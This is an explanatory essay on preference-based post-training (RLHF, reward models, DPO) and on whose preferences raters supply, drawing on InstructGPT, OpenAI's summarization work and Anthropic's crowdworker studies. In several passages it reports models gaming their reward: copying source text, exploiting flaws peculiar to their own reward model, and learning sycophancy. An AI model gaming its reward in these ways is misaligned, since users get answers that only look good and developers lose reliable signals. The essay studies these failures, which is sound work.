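# Training language models on preferences supplied by people other than the user

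## How a model learns from preferences, and who can supply them

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers make one by training a neural network on a very large body of writing until it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) well. The result of this first stage, the base model, does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages, compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an act of Congress and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

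Those later stages are called post-training, and much of post-training uses preferences, meaning judgements that one answer is better than another. The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Mostly, the judgements come from someone other than the person who asked the question. Professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, according to Lambert's chapter on preference data in the same book. Other AI models also make some of the judgements, but nobody outside the companies knows what proportion.

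Here, the user is whoever writes the prompt and receives the answer. The rater is the person or AI model that judges which answer is better, and a rater who is not the user is a third-party rater. The preference signal is the training data that show which answers are better, mostly comparisons between two answers. How much it matters that a third party supplies this signal depends on the stage of training at which the judgements are used and on the rater's role.

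### From written answers to a reward

Supervised fine-tuning comes first. A person writes a good answer to a prompt, and training adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to produce that answer. For a prompt x and a written answer y, training lowers

−log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y. This is the step that turns a model that continues text into one that answers, as *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book on post-training, describes it.

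Here the third party writes the response. If a user types "something for my mother's funeral", the writer has to decide whether that means a poem, a speech or a list of readings. Training treats that decision as the correct answer, and the formula has no way to record that it was a guess.

Writing good answers is slow, and people can often tell which of two answers is better when they could not have written the better one. So in the next step the model produces two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks one. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns such picks into scores. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

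P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference counts: add ten points to both answers and the prediction stays the same.

A reward model is a network that learns these scores. It usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with a new last layer that puts out a single number instead of text. Training lowers the following quantity, averaged over all the comparisons:

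−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

If the reward model already scores the preferred answer two points higher, this loss is 0.13. If it scores the preferred answer two points lower, the loss is 2.13 and training changes the scores a lot. After enough comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no rater has read.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard account, in which the labelers' choices come from a hidden reward and the reward model estimates it. The reward is therefore the labelers', and the user appears only through the prompt x. Many things besides the quality of the answer affect this single number. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert lists tone, format and length, along with the rater's culture and the interface the rater worked in. He also points out that real preferences drift over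 time and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no single score can represent.

Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model in the rater's place. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the language model toward answers that score well. The danger is that the reward model is accurate only on answers resembling the ones that raters compared, while the language model, under pressure to score, moves away from those. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and maximize the average of

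r(x, y) − β · log( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) )

Here p₀ is the starting model, normally the one produced by supervised fine-tuning, and β is the weight of the penalty. The penalty lowers the score of an answer that has become much more probable than it was under the starting model. The average of the second part, without β, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty also keeps the model from putting nearly all its probability on a single high-scoring answer.

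This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues use as the starting point for their own method:

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The new probability of an answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by Z(x), the number that makes the probabilities of all answers sum to one. A larger β reduces the influence of the reward and keeps the model closer to the starting model.

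Nobody rates answers during this stage, but the raters' earlier choices strongly influence how the model is trained on answers they never saw. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) point out in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* that errors in a preference model do not average out under optimization, because the language model moves towards the answers that the preference model overrates. This is commonly called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward in a way its designers did not want. Lambert and Calandra (2023) had described a related fault in *The Alignment Ceiling*. Engineers tend to assume that a rising reward means an improving model, even though the reward model comes from a closed set of comparisons that does not match the people who will use the product. The developer's own judgement also affects the result through the choice of β, since a small β places a lot of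 trust in the raters.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution round. If the reward determines the trained model's probabilities, then one can work back from the probabilities to the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference, so it cancels. That leaves a loss which developers can apply to the language model directly:

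−log σ( β · log[ p(preferred) / p₀(preferred) ] − β · log[ p(rejected) / p₀(rejected) ] )

DPO training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with the largest updates on pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order. It is simpler than reinforcement learning from human feedback and takes less compute, since the model does not have to write new answers during training. It does not change who can supply the preferences, because both methods use the same comparisons, make the same assumption about them, and have the same ideal solution.

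Current recipes usually combine supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, according to *WildTrace* (2026). Much of the reinforcement learning now takes its reward from a program, rather than a rater, that checks a mathematical answer or runs the tests on a piece of code. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rewards based on rubrics. Somebody writes the criteria, an LLM judge (a language model that scores answers) applies them one by one, and training combines the results into one number. Third parties still take part, now by writing the criteria and choosing the judge. The same paper notes that even in mathematics, checking correctness does not settle what else to reward or how much. Lambert places the remaining work of preference training largely in style and in subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. A rater and a user can differ on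 these without either being wrong.

### The people around one answer

Suppose a father asks the chatbot on a pharmacy chain's website about fever medicine for his daughter. He is the user, and the pharmacy deploys the model. A different company trained the model and wrote the guidelines that tell raters how to judge answers. Some months earlier, a contractor supplied the preference signal by following those guidelines to rate answers to other people's questions. The daughter, who takes the medicine, is the fifth party. She has the most at stake, but she didn't write the question or the guidelines, didn't rate any answers, and will never read the chatbot's reply.

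*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, draws much the same distinctions between the labelers, the researchers who instruct them, the customers who build products, the end users of those products, and the wider population that the answers may affect. These parties can want different things. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which is not necessarily what those people want.

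The people who write the guidelines are the hardest party to observe. A company that buys labels agrees on the instructions with its vendor, and Lambert describes these documents as intricate and full of corner cases and priorities. Outsiders normally never see them. He adds that nobody outside can audit the chain from guidelines to data to the finished model's behaviour. So when a model has an odd habit, an outsider cannot tell whether the raters followed their instructions or ignored them.

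Sometimes the user and the rater are the same person, as when a chat product shows a user two answers and asks which is better, or offers a thumbs-up button. A contractor paid to make up prompts and judge the answers is an in-between case. Strictly speaking, he is rating answers to his own prompts, but he doesn't have the problems he writes about, such as a daughter with a fever, so he can say which answer he liked but not which one would have helped.

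### The gap between the user's reward and the rater's

Write u for the user's reward and r for the rater's. For any prompt and any answer,

u(x, y) = r(x, y) + g(x, y)

where g is the gap. The equation is bookkeeping and true by definition. Its use is to show what training leaves out: every formula above works on r, and none of them contains g.

A gap between a rater's scores and the user's does not always do harm. If the rater scores every answer to a given prompt lower by the same amount, training produces the same model. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that two rewards lead to the same optimal model if they differ only by a function of the prompt. The gap matters when it changes the differences between answers' scores, and most of all when it changes the order of the answers.

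The most obvious reason a rater's preferences might differ from the user's is missing information. The rater sees only the prompt, while the user knows why they wrote it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labelers had to infer what the user meant from the text alone and could not see where the answer would be used. Even a conscientious rater has this problem, though more context might solve it.

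Raters and users can also differ in taste, and this difference remains even when the raters have full information. Lambert's textbook prints two replies to a person who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One is brisk and tells them to stop overthinking it. The other begins with sympathy and suggests a single practice run. Two people could know everything about that person and still disagree on which reply is better. The only ways to close this gap are to find raters who share the users' tastes or to train different models for different people.

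Raters and users both have incentives that can distort their judgments. Rating is a paid job, and Ouyang and colleagues count that context among the influences on their labelers' preferences. A rater with a queue of items may favour an answer that looks thorough, since someone else will have to act on it. Users like to hear that they are right, and a model that learns from their approval can learn sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or warranted. Lambert credits John Schulman, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, with asking whether the person who wrote the prompt should rate the answers at all. If a third party is less open to flattery than the user, part of the gap between their preferences is worth having.

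Finally, the developer may intend to overrule the user. For example, its guidelines can instruct raters to prefer a refusal when someone asks for help hurting a third person. The refusal then gets a high reward from the rater, even though the user would give it a low one. Giving raters more context or matching them better to users would not change this, because it is not a mistake. Any dispute would be about whether the developer has the right to decide.

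If raters and users disagree about an answer, the cause may be a missing fact, a preference for long answers, pressure to get through a queue or a line in the guidelines. A single comparison does not show which. It is also unclear how large the gap between raters' and users' preferences typically is in commercial practice. Lambert lists as an open question whether labels made in a workplace carry over to end users.

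### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has two candidate answers, one longer than the other. Raters prefer the longer answer 70% of the time, but users would prefer it 40% of the time.

Inverting the Bradley-Terry formula gives the difference in reward between the longer answer and the shorter one. This difference is ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85 for raters and ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.41 for users. The two values are about 1.25 apart, which is enough to reverse the ranking of the two answers.

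Suppose the starting model gives each answer half the time and the penalty weight β is 0.5. With only two answers, the odds of the longer one in the exact solution are the starting odds times exp(difference / β). Training on the raters' preferences gives odds of about 5.4 to 1, so the model produces the longer answer about 84% of the time. Training on the users' preferences gives odds of about 0.44 to 1, so the model produces it about 31% of the time.

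The model's 84% is higher than the raters' 70%. With β at 1 the model would have matched the raters' 70% exactly, and with β at 0.25 it would produce the longer answer 97% of the time. The weaker the penalty, the more the model exaggerates a moderate preference, and the more the two possible models differ. The users in this example would also have been better off with no preference training, because they lean toward the short answer and the untrained model gave it to them half the time.

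Collecting more labels from these raters reduces noise but does not close the gap between their preferences and the users'. With 100 independent comparisons, the standard error on the 70% is about 4.6 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is about 0.46. As the data grows, the estimated reward difference approaches 0.85 and the trained model approaches 84%. Rafailov and colleagues note that the fit is consistent under suitable assumptions, which means that with enough data it approaches the preference distribution behind the comparisons, in this case the labelers'. Hiring more people of the same kind, under the same guidelines, only evens out individual quirks. By contrast, 100 comparisons from users would be enough to reveal a difference of 30 points, since the standard error on their 40% is only about 5 points.

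The 70% in this example could mean that seven raters in ten always want the longer answer, or that each rater picks it seven times in ten. The formula is the same in both cases. Formenti and colleagues observe that the figure is usually read the first way, as the chance that a rater picked at random prefers the longer answer, and argue that it should instead represent one decision-maker's uncertainty. On the usual reading, training averages over raters who disagree. Users disagree too, so a model that gives the longer answer 31% of the time, regardless of who is asking, will often give it to someone who wanted the shorter one.

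### Three jobs a rater can have

A difference between a rater's preferences and a user's is a fault only if the rater was supposed to stand in for the user. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers seldom make the rater's role clear, and that there are three possible roles.

The raters' job may be to apply the developers' views about good answers, because the developers don't have time to judge every case themselves. A rater then does well by choosing what the developers would have chosen, and the developers have no reason not to correct a rater who chooses differently.

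Raters may instead supply evidence, in which case their judgements give the developers a reason to change their own minds. The evidence can concern a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or what a community thinks, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. A pharmacist's expertise makes their judgement better evidence about the dose, but not about the joke.

Under authority, the least familiar of the three, raters have standing to decide because of who they are, whether or not they are right. Coyne does not think a lone contractor has this standing. A group might, if it is a random or representative selection of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by it. Such a group would resemble a small legislature. One objection is that raters answer to the company that set up the process. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then keep their distance.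 This reply works to the extent that the developer keeps its distance too, and a developer that can rewrite the guidelines and collect the data again after an unwelcome result has handed over little authority.

Each job affects how to choose raters, word their instructions, check their work and combine their verdicts. The table follows Coyne in separating evidence about facts from evidence about opinion.

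| Job | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check | How to combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Against the developers' own labels, or by agreement among raters | One verdict; disagreement is noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | By agreement among raters | One verdict is usually enough |
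| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people who read the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither agreement nor developers' labels | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random or representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither agreement nor developers' labels | A question of fairness; majority rule is the default |

The column on checking matters most in practice. Inter-rater agreement, how often raters give the same judgement on the same item, is a routine measure of quality. It makes sense when there is one right answer. When raters represent a divided public, high agreement may only mean that somebody has screened out the disagreement.

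The last column connects with the arithmetic above. Suppose many raters judge each pair, 70% of them choose the longer answer, and the developer records only the majority's choice. Every label then favors the longer answer, and the best-fitting reward difference, which was 0.85, now has no upper limit. Only the other restraints on training hold it down. Little is lost if the raters were applying company policy and the 30% were mistakes, but if the 30% reflected a minority view among the public, recording only the majority's choice removes that view before training begins.

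Whether a gap between raters and users is a problem also depends on the raters' job. Under extension, the gap that matters is between raters and the developer, and raters can differ widely from users without anything having gone wrong. When raters serve as evidence of what users want, the whole gap between them and users is error. Under authority, the raters' decision stands even for a user who would have chosen otherwise.

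Coyne warns about pipelines that mix these jobs. Extension cannot be combined with authority, because it involves selecting raters who agree with the developers and overruling them when they stray, and raters then lack the independence that authority requires. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, since they aim at different targets. The exception is when a developer only wants to get the facts right or to follow the community, and so should pick raters for how well they know the facts or the community. Evidence and authority combine more easily. Coyne borrows the comparison with a jury, whose verdict people accept partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because of how the court picked the jurors.

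Coyne describes three ways a bad mixture can go wrong. In self-defeat, one part of the pipeline undoes another, as when a company recruits people to represent community standards and then drops those who disagree with its staff. Fragmentation comes from vague guidelines. If the instructions ask for "harmless" answers without saying whose idea of harm counts, one rater will guess at company policy, another will consult her conscience and a third will imagine what the neighbours would think, and the reward model will learn a mix of all three standards. Misattribution occurs when the public account of the pipeline doesn't match how it works. Coyne considers this especially troubling because a company can say that it deferred to experts or to the public, and appear to share the blame for a harmful answer, when it kept control throughout.

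Coyne proposes using different pipelines for different kinds of questions. Raters who extend the developer's taste can judge tone of voice, since there is no fact to find and the developer has some claim to decide how its product talks. Judging medication doses requires evidence about facts, and judging offensiveness requires evidence about opinion. He treats it as a matter for authority whether a model should take a position on a contested political question.

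The case for separate pipelines is conceptual. Coyne cites some empirical support for judging answers aspect by aspect, but he did not test separate pipelines, and he says researchers still need to test how much the wording of instructions changes what raters do. Several pipelines also cost more than one, and developers must decide explicitly how much tone should count against accuracy when the two conflict, which a single overall comparison leaves implicit. Coyne answers that somebody has to set those weights in any case, and that developers should decide, as they do for the labels, whether to set them by their own judgement, by evidence or by the decision of a representative group.

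## Hired contractors: InstructGPT and Anthropic's early assistant

InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022, is the founding example of a general-purpose model trained on hired raters' judgements. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs, and most of the prompts behind those rankings came from OpenAI's customers. Coyne classes the project as extension, meaning that the contractors' job was to apply the researchers' judgement. The researchers had good reason to want raters who agreed with them, because in an earlier OpenAI project the two groups had looked for different qualities and the model had learned the raters' preferences.

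### A summarizer that learned to copy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Raters from Scale AI, a data-labelling company, saw four candidate summaries at a time and picked the best. The researchers explained the task with written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had judged themselves.

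After training on 60,000 labels, the model had become what the researchers call a "smart copier". It rarely paraphrased, and it copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. It was somewhat selective about what it copied, and usually skipped an opening "hi" or "hello".

Raters preferred the trained model's summaries to summaries written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. A baseline that simply returned the first three sentences of the text beat the human summaries even more often, 97% of the time on Reddit posts and 89% on news articles. Raters also preferred this baseline to the trained model, by 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and 60% to 40% on news articles.

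Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the raters' preference for copied text. The first is that the instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy but never mentioned copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 and 29 of the copying model's summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. Under this explanation, the raters followed their instructions and the fault was in the guidelines, but it doesn't explain why they liked copied text so much more than the human summaries. The second explanation is that some raters were checking mainly for copying because it let them work quickly.

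The labels also showed the mismatch. On Reddit posts, the researchers chose the same summary as one another about 60% of the time but the same one as the raters only 46% of the time. Random guessing would give 25%. The researchers missed the problem partly because labels went into training as they arrived, so the reward model might already have been trained on a careless rater's labels by the time anyone identified that rater.

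They also called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the workforce that trained it. A high score then shows that the model has learned what those raters reward, which may not be what anyone else wanted. The copying model's 96% score is an example, and InstructGPT's win rates three years later came from the same kind of test.

OpenAI's next summarization project tried to fix the mismatch by working more closely with the raters. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), OpenAI gave raters detailed instructions during onboarding, an open channel to the researchers, and feedback on their individual work. Raters then agreed with researchers about which of two summaries was better 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

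The researchers did not agree with one another much more often. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the paper on that project, reports that they agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs and about 80% of the easiest. Agreement reached about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons. Taking the majority choice of three raters also raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

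Discussion can produce agreement as high as 95%. Using it was fine for this project because the stated aim, which Coyne quotes, was to produce summaries as good as possible "according to our judgments". If the aim had been to find out what readers want from a summary, coaching the raters towards the researchers' view would have spoiled the evidence.

### Who wrote the prompts and who judged the answers

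For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues kept the close contact with contractors and added a hiring test. Candidates came from Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. They flagged sensitive passages and ranked answers to prompts, and the researchers compared the results with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded out of seven. The researchers made the final choice subjectively, with soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging, 75% agreement on ranking, and a grade of six for the written answers.

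Candidates also had to say for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI used this question to build a team with broad coverage because it could not legally hire by demographic group. Coyne points out that using a question to find people who notice things the researchers would miss is in tension with the rest of the test, where checking agreement selects people who see things as the researchers do.

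The contractors' work went into three datasets:

| Training stage | Prompts written by contractors | Prompts from customers | Total | What contractors did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | Wrote an answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | Ranked four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing; the reward model scored the answers |

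Customers wrote only 11% of the prompts in the first dataset, 80% in the second and all of them in the third. Contractors had to write prompts at the start because people seldom sent instructions to GPT-3, the model InstructGPT was built on, and instead sent text for it to continue. The first row also overstates how varied the data was, since the researchers built several training items from a single instruction from a contractor by swapping the examples that went with it.

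Ranking was an efficient way to collect comparisons, because four ranked answers give six pairs and nine give 36. But for cost reasons, most items were judged by only one contractor, so for those items nobody could know whether a second contractor would have chosen differently.

The customers' prompts came from the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, where OpenAI repeatedly notified users that it might train on what they typed. The researchers left out data from customers' finished products and took at most about 200 prompts from each customer.

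### The guidelines

Under the guidelines, contractors were to work out what the person who wrote the prompt had wanted, and to skip the item if that was very unclear. The guidelines also advised against assuming too much, for example that "football" meant the American game or that "the president" meant the American one. For borderline cases in the final evaluation, contractors had to imagine being the user and ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

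While producing training data, contractors put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks. Ouyang and colleagues say the evaluation priorities reflect what they really cared about, but that training a model to put harmlessness first would have required hard decisions about when it should refuse, which they left for later. Because the researchers could reverse the contractors' priorities by editing their instructions, the contractors' choices don't simply show what people prefer.

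At least one of InstructGPT's habits, hedging, may come from the guidelines given to contractors. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that nobody could predict this accurately and listed several factors before mentioning that the pumpkin might be smashed. The researchers suspect that contractors rewarded this sort of hedging because the instructions told them to reward humility about what one knows. They did not test this by training on labels collected under different instructions, and they say that the effect of instructions needs more study.

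### The win rates

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prompt with worked examples to help it follow instructions. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

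The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks with instructions. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to the kinds of task involved. Public collections favour tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers asked for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Customers therefore shaped InstructGPT by determining which tasks it was trained on, although they had no say in which answers were good.

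### What the transfer tests measured

Ziegler and colleagues had raised an objection to their own work that also applies to a win rate judged by the contractors who trained the model. Ouyang and colleagues therefore checked whether the results carried over to other people.

OpenAI hired a second group of contractors from the same vendors. This group took no screening test and produced no training data, but it preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened group. Its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group, so screening had not produced a group that agreed more.

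In another check, the researchers split the contractors who supplied training data into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, rotating through all five. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of contractors in the left-out group 69.6% of the time.

Whether the reward models' 72.4% accuracy in predicting contractors' choices is good depends on how the contractors' disagreements were spread across pairs of answers. Suppose that for every pair, a share q of contractors prefers the more popular answer. Two contractors picked at random then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². The contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, which gives a q of about 84%, so a perfect reward model, which always chose the popular answer, would match an individual contractor 84% of the time. At the other extreme,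 contractors are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. A perfect reward model would then match them only 72.6% of the time, barely more than the real models did. The agreement rate alone isn't enough to determine which case is closer to the truth.

These checks are decent evidence that InstructGPT had learned more than the quirks of 40 people. But they all compare contractors with other contractors, each reading a stranger's prompt. In the notation of the previous section, they compare one rater's r with another's without measuring u, the reward of the person who wrote the prompt. If all the contractors misread a prompt in the same way, they would agree with each other and the reward model would predict their ratings correctly, but the customer would get the wrong answer.

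One of the paper's illustrative prompts reads "Baby name ideas for a boy: 1. Alfred 2. Theo 3." A contractor can tell that the list should continue with boys' names, probably old-fashioned ones, but doesn't know the surname, whether a cousin is already called Arthur, or which names one parent has vetoed. Asking a second contractor doesn't help, because they don't know these things either.

Contractors sometimes knew they were guessing. They marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous and 7.9% of the test prompts as having unclear intent. Nobody counted the prompts that looked clear but were misunderstood, because that would have required going back to the customers. OpenAI had a way to reach them, since it was already showing them a notice about data use, but it did not ask them for the study which answers they preferred.

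Ouyang and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the contractors' preferences that this kind of training makes models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size does.

The conclusion is still plausible where the difference in quality is large, as it often was between these two models. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with three more story requests, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Hardly any customer could have wanted GPT-3's reply. The contractors' judgments are much weaker evidence of what customers would prefer when both answers are competent and the choice depends on what the customer had in mind.

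### Whose preferences the model followed

Ouyang and colleagues named several groups under the heading "Who are we aligning to?" The contractors come first because they supplied the data. Of the nineteen who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, about three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. Next come the researchers, who wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. Customers also influenced the model through their prompts, but they were not typical of the people who use language models, let alone of everyone affected by them. Most had joined through a waitlist, and the first names on it were OpenAI employees.

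The paper claims only that the method can align a model with a particular group for a particular purpose, not that this was the right group. The researchers suggest giving more weight to members of a minority when a text mainly affects that minority, or training models that can adopt the preferences of different groups. They do not think any process could satisfy everybody.

This list of influences is candid, but the influences were far from equal. The researchers chose the contractors partly for agreeing with them, told the contractors what to value, and answered their questions. Customers chose the subjects, but when a customer disagreed with the guidelines about what made a good answer, the data could not reflect the customer's view.

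### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic took a looser approach in the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote that they did not aim to define "helpful" and "harmless", and mostly let their crowdworkers interpret the words for themselves. The workers came largely from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker chatted with a model and chose between two possible replies at every turn, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply.

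The researchers spot-checked workers' writing rather than selecting workers who agreed with them, guessing that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be good judges. They looked most closely at the roughly 20 workers who had produced about 80% of the data. They hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Coyne therefore classes the project as evidence. However, the 20 or so people who did most of the work were a small crowd, smaller than OpenAI's team of contractors.

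Coyne also accuses Anthropic of diluting that evidence by discussing hard cases with the workers on Slack, a messaging service. But in their account of the data collection, Bai and colleagues say the channel was meant to ensure fair pay and let workers report problems. If that was its main use, Coyne's charge is weaker than it looks.

When the researchers later compared labels on about 320 examples, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, which they called poor. Choosing at random would produce 50% agreement, so this would be a serious failure if the workers were meant to extend the researchers' own judgment. The result is harder to interpret if the workers were supplying independent evidence, because the researchers might have been the ones who were wrong.

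The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it was trained only on the crowdworkers' judgements. This is probably because individual mistakes partly cancel out when a model learns from many judgements. The researchers suspected that this sample was unusual, so the comparison is weak evidence. On a separate set of comparisons that Anthropic wrote to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model chose correctly 86% of the time, while people in another laboratory's study had averaged 75%.

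Mistakes that the workers shared did not cancel out. The instructions said that "lying isn't helpful", but nobody expected workers to check facts, and they often preferred answers containing broken web links. The reward model had a similar weakness. In one test pair, about how American presidential elections work, it scored a confident explanation with wrong numbers of electors much higher than a reply that admitted to not knowing. Bai and colleagues conclude that human feedback stops penalizing a model's errors once they are subtle enough.

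Bai and colleagues also ran their own transfer test. They divided the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained an assistant against one reward model while also scoring it with the other. The two agreed well until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first gave higher scores than the second because the assistant had begun to exploit errors peculiar to its own reward model. This is a useful check for reward hacking, but both halves came from the same workers, so it could not expose a preference that those workers shared and users did not. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that their prediction of how often people will prefer the trained model holds if the crowdworkers represent those people well.

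### Raters who play the user

Anthropic's workers wrote the messages, so they did not have to guess what a stranger meant, but they had no real need for the answers. Bai and colleagues noticed the same problem in conversations they had commissioned from professional writers. Many of the prompts were easy, and it was hard to imagine anyone getting much practical value from the answers. Crowdworkers preferred the trained assistant's replies to the writers' own about 56% of the time, but the researchers treat this result with caution because of these prompts.

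To collect harmlessness data, the workers posed as users trying to get the model to use toxic language or help with something like a bank robbery, and then picked the more harmful of its two replies. Training treated that reply as the worse one, though a user who really made such a request would presumably have preferred it.

The workers made about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness. A reward model trained on only one of these sets did much worse than chance on the other, because the more helpful reply to a dangerous request is often the more harmful one. Training on both together worked better, particularly in larger models. Because workers collecting the harmfulness data always chose the more harmful reply, those conversations got steadily worse, and the data contained few examples of handling a bad request well. Bai and colleagues thought this had made it harder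 to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to have workers choose the better reply instead.

### Hired raters now

The models these projects produced are long out of date, but AI companies still hire raters, in far greater numbers and usually through a vendor. Surge AI, a San Francisco company founded in 2020, has supplied OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024 and about 110 employees in 2025. Reuters reported in July 2025 that it had contracted with more than a million labelers. They would not all have been working at once, but researchers could not answer questions from that many people in a chat room, as OpenAI's could with 40 contractors.

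Surge still sells example answers and preference comparisons, but it now also sells reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model practises and receives a score. It emphasizes specialized fields such as medicine, law and the academic disciplines. A specialist who designs a task and decides what counts as success has more influence than a contractor who picks between two finished answers, because the specialist's scoring applies to every attempt the model makes.

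Rating is still a paid job, and its terms are in dispute. A proposed class action filed in California in May 2025 alleges that Surge misclassified its labelers as independent contractors rather than employees.

Surge also supplies data for evaluating models, and in 2026 it began publishing its own benchmarks. If a developer buys both its training data and its tests from the same workforce, a rising score may only mean the model has learned what that workforce likes. Ziegler and colleagues ran into this problem with their copying model.

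## Outside judges compared with the people they judge for

InstructGPT's researchers compared contractors with other contractors, but never with the customers who wrote the prompts. Researchers who study search engines, film recommendations and emotional language have compared outside judges with the people they judge for. They collect first-party labels, which are people's judgements about their own need, text or feeling, and then ask outsiders to judge the same items on those people's behalf. The rate of disagreement between them is the most direct measure available of the gap between a user's reward and a rater's.

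### Searchers and the people who grade search results

To test and tune a search engine, a company usually pays people to judge which pages are useful for other people's searches. These graders can all misread a query in the same way. For example, they may treat a website's name as a request for information about the site when the searcher only wants to go there.

Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, describe how Microsoft checked Bing's search graders against searchers. Most of the searchers were Microsoft employees and contractors doing ordinary searches, and some were members of the public who sent in feedback. They marked at least two results as good, neutral or bad, at or near the time of the search and with the whole results page in view. Microsoft turned these marks into about 2.5 million pairs, each with a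 better and a worse result, covering about ten languages and about fifty countries. A grader gets a pair right by scoring the searcher's preferred result higher.

| Who graded | Accuracy compared with typical crowd workers | Cost compared with typical crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Best crowd workers, with training and close oversight | +19% | 5 times |
| Microsoft employees, mainly engineers and scientists who work on search metrics | +24% | 8 times |
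| GPT-4, with the best prompt Microsoft found | +28% | one twentieth |

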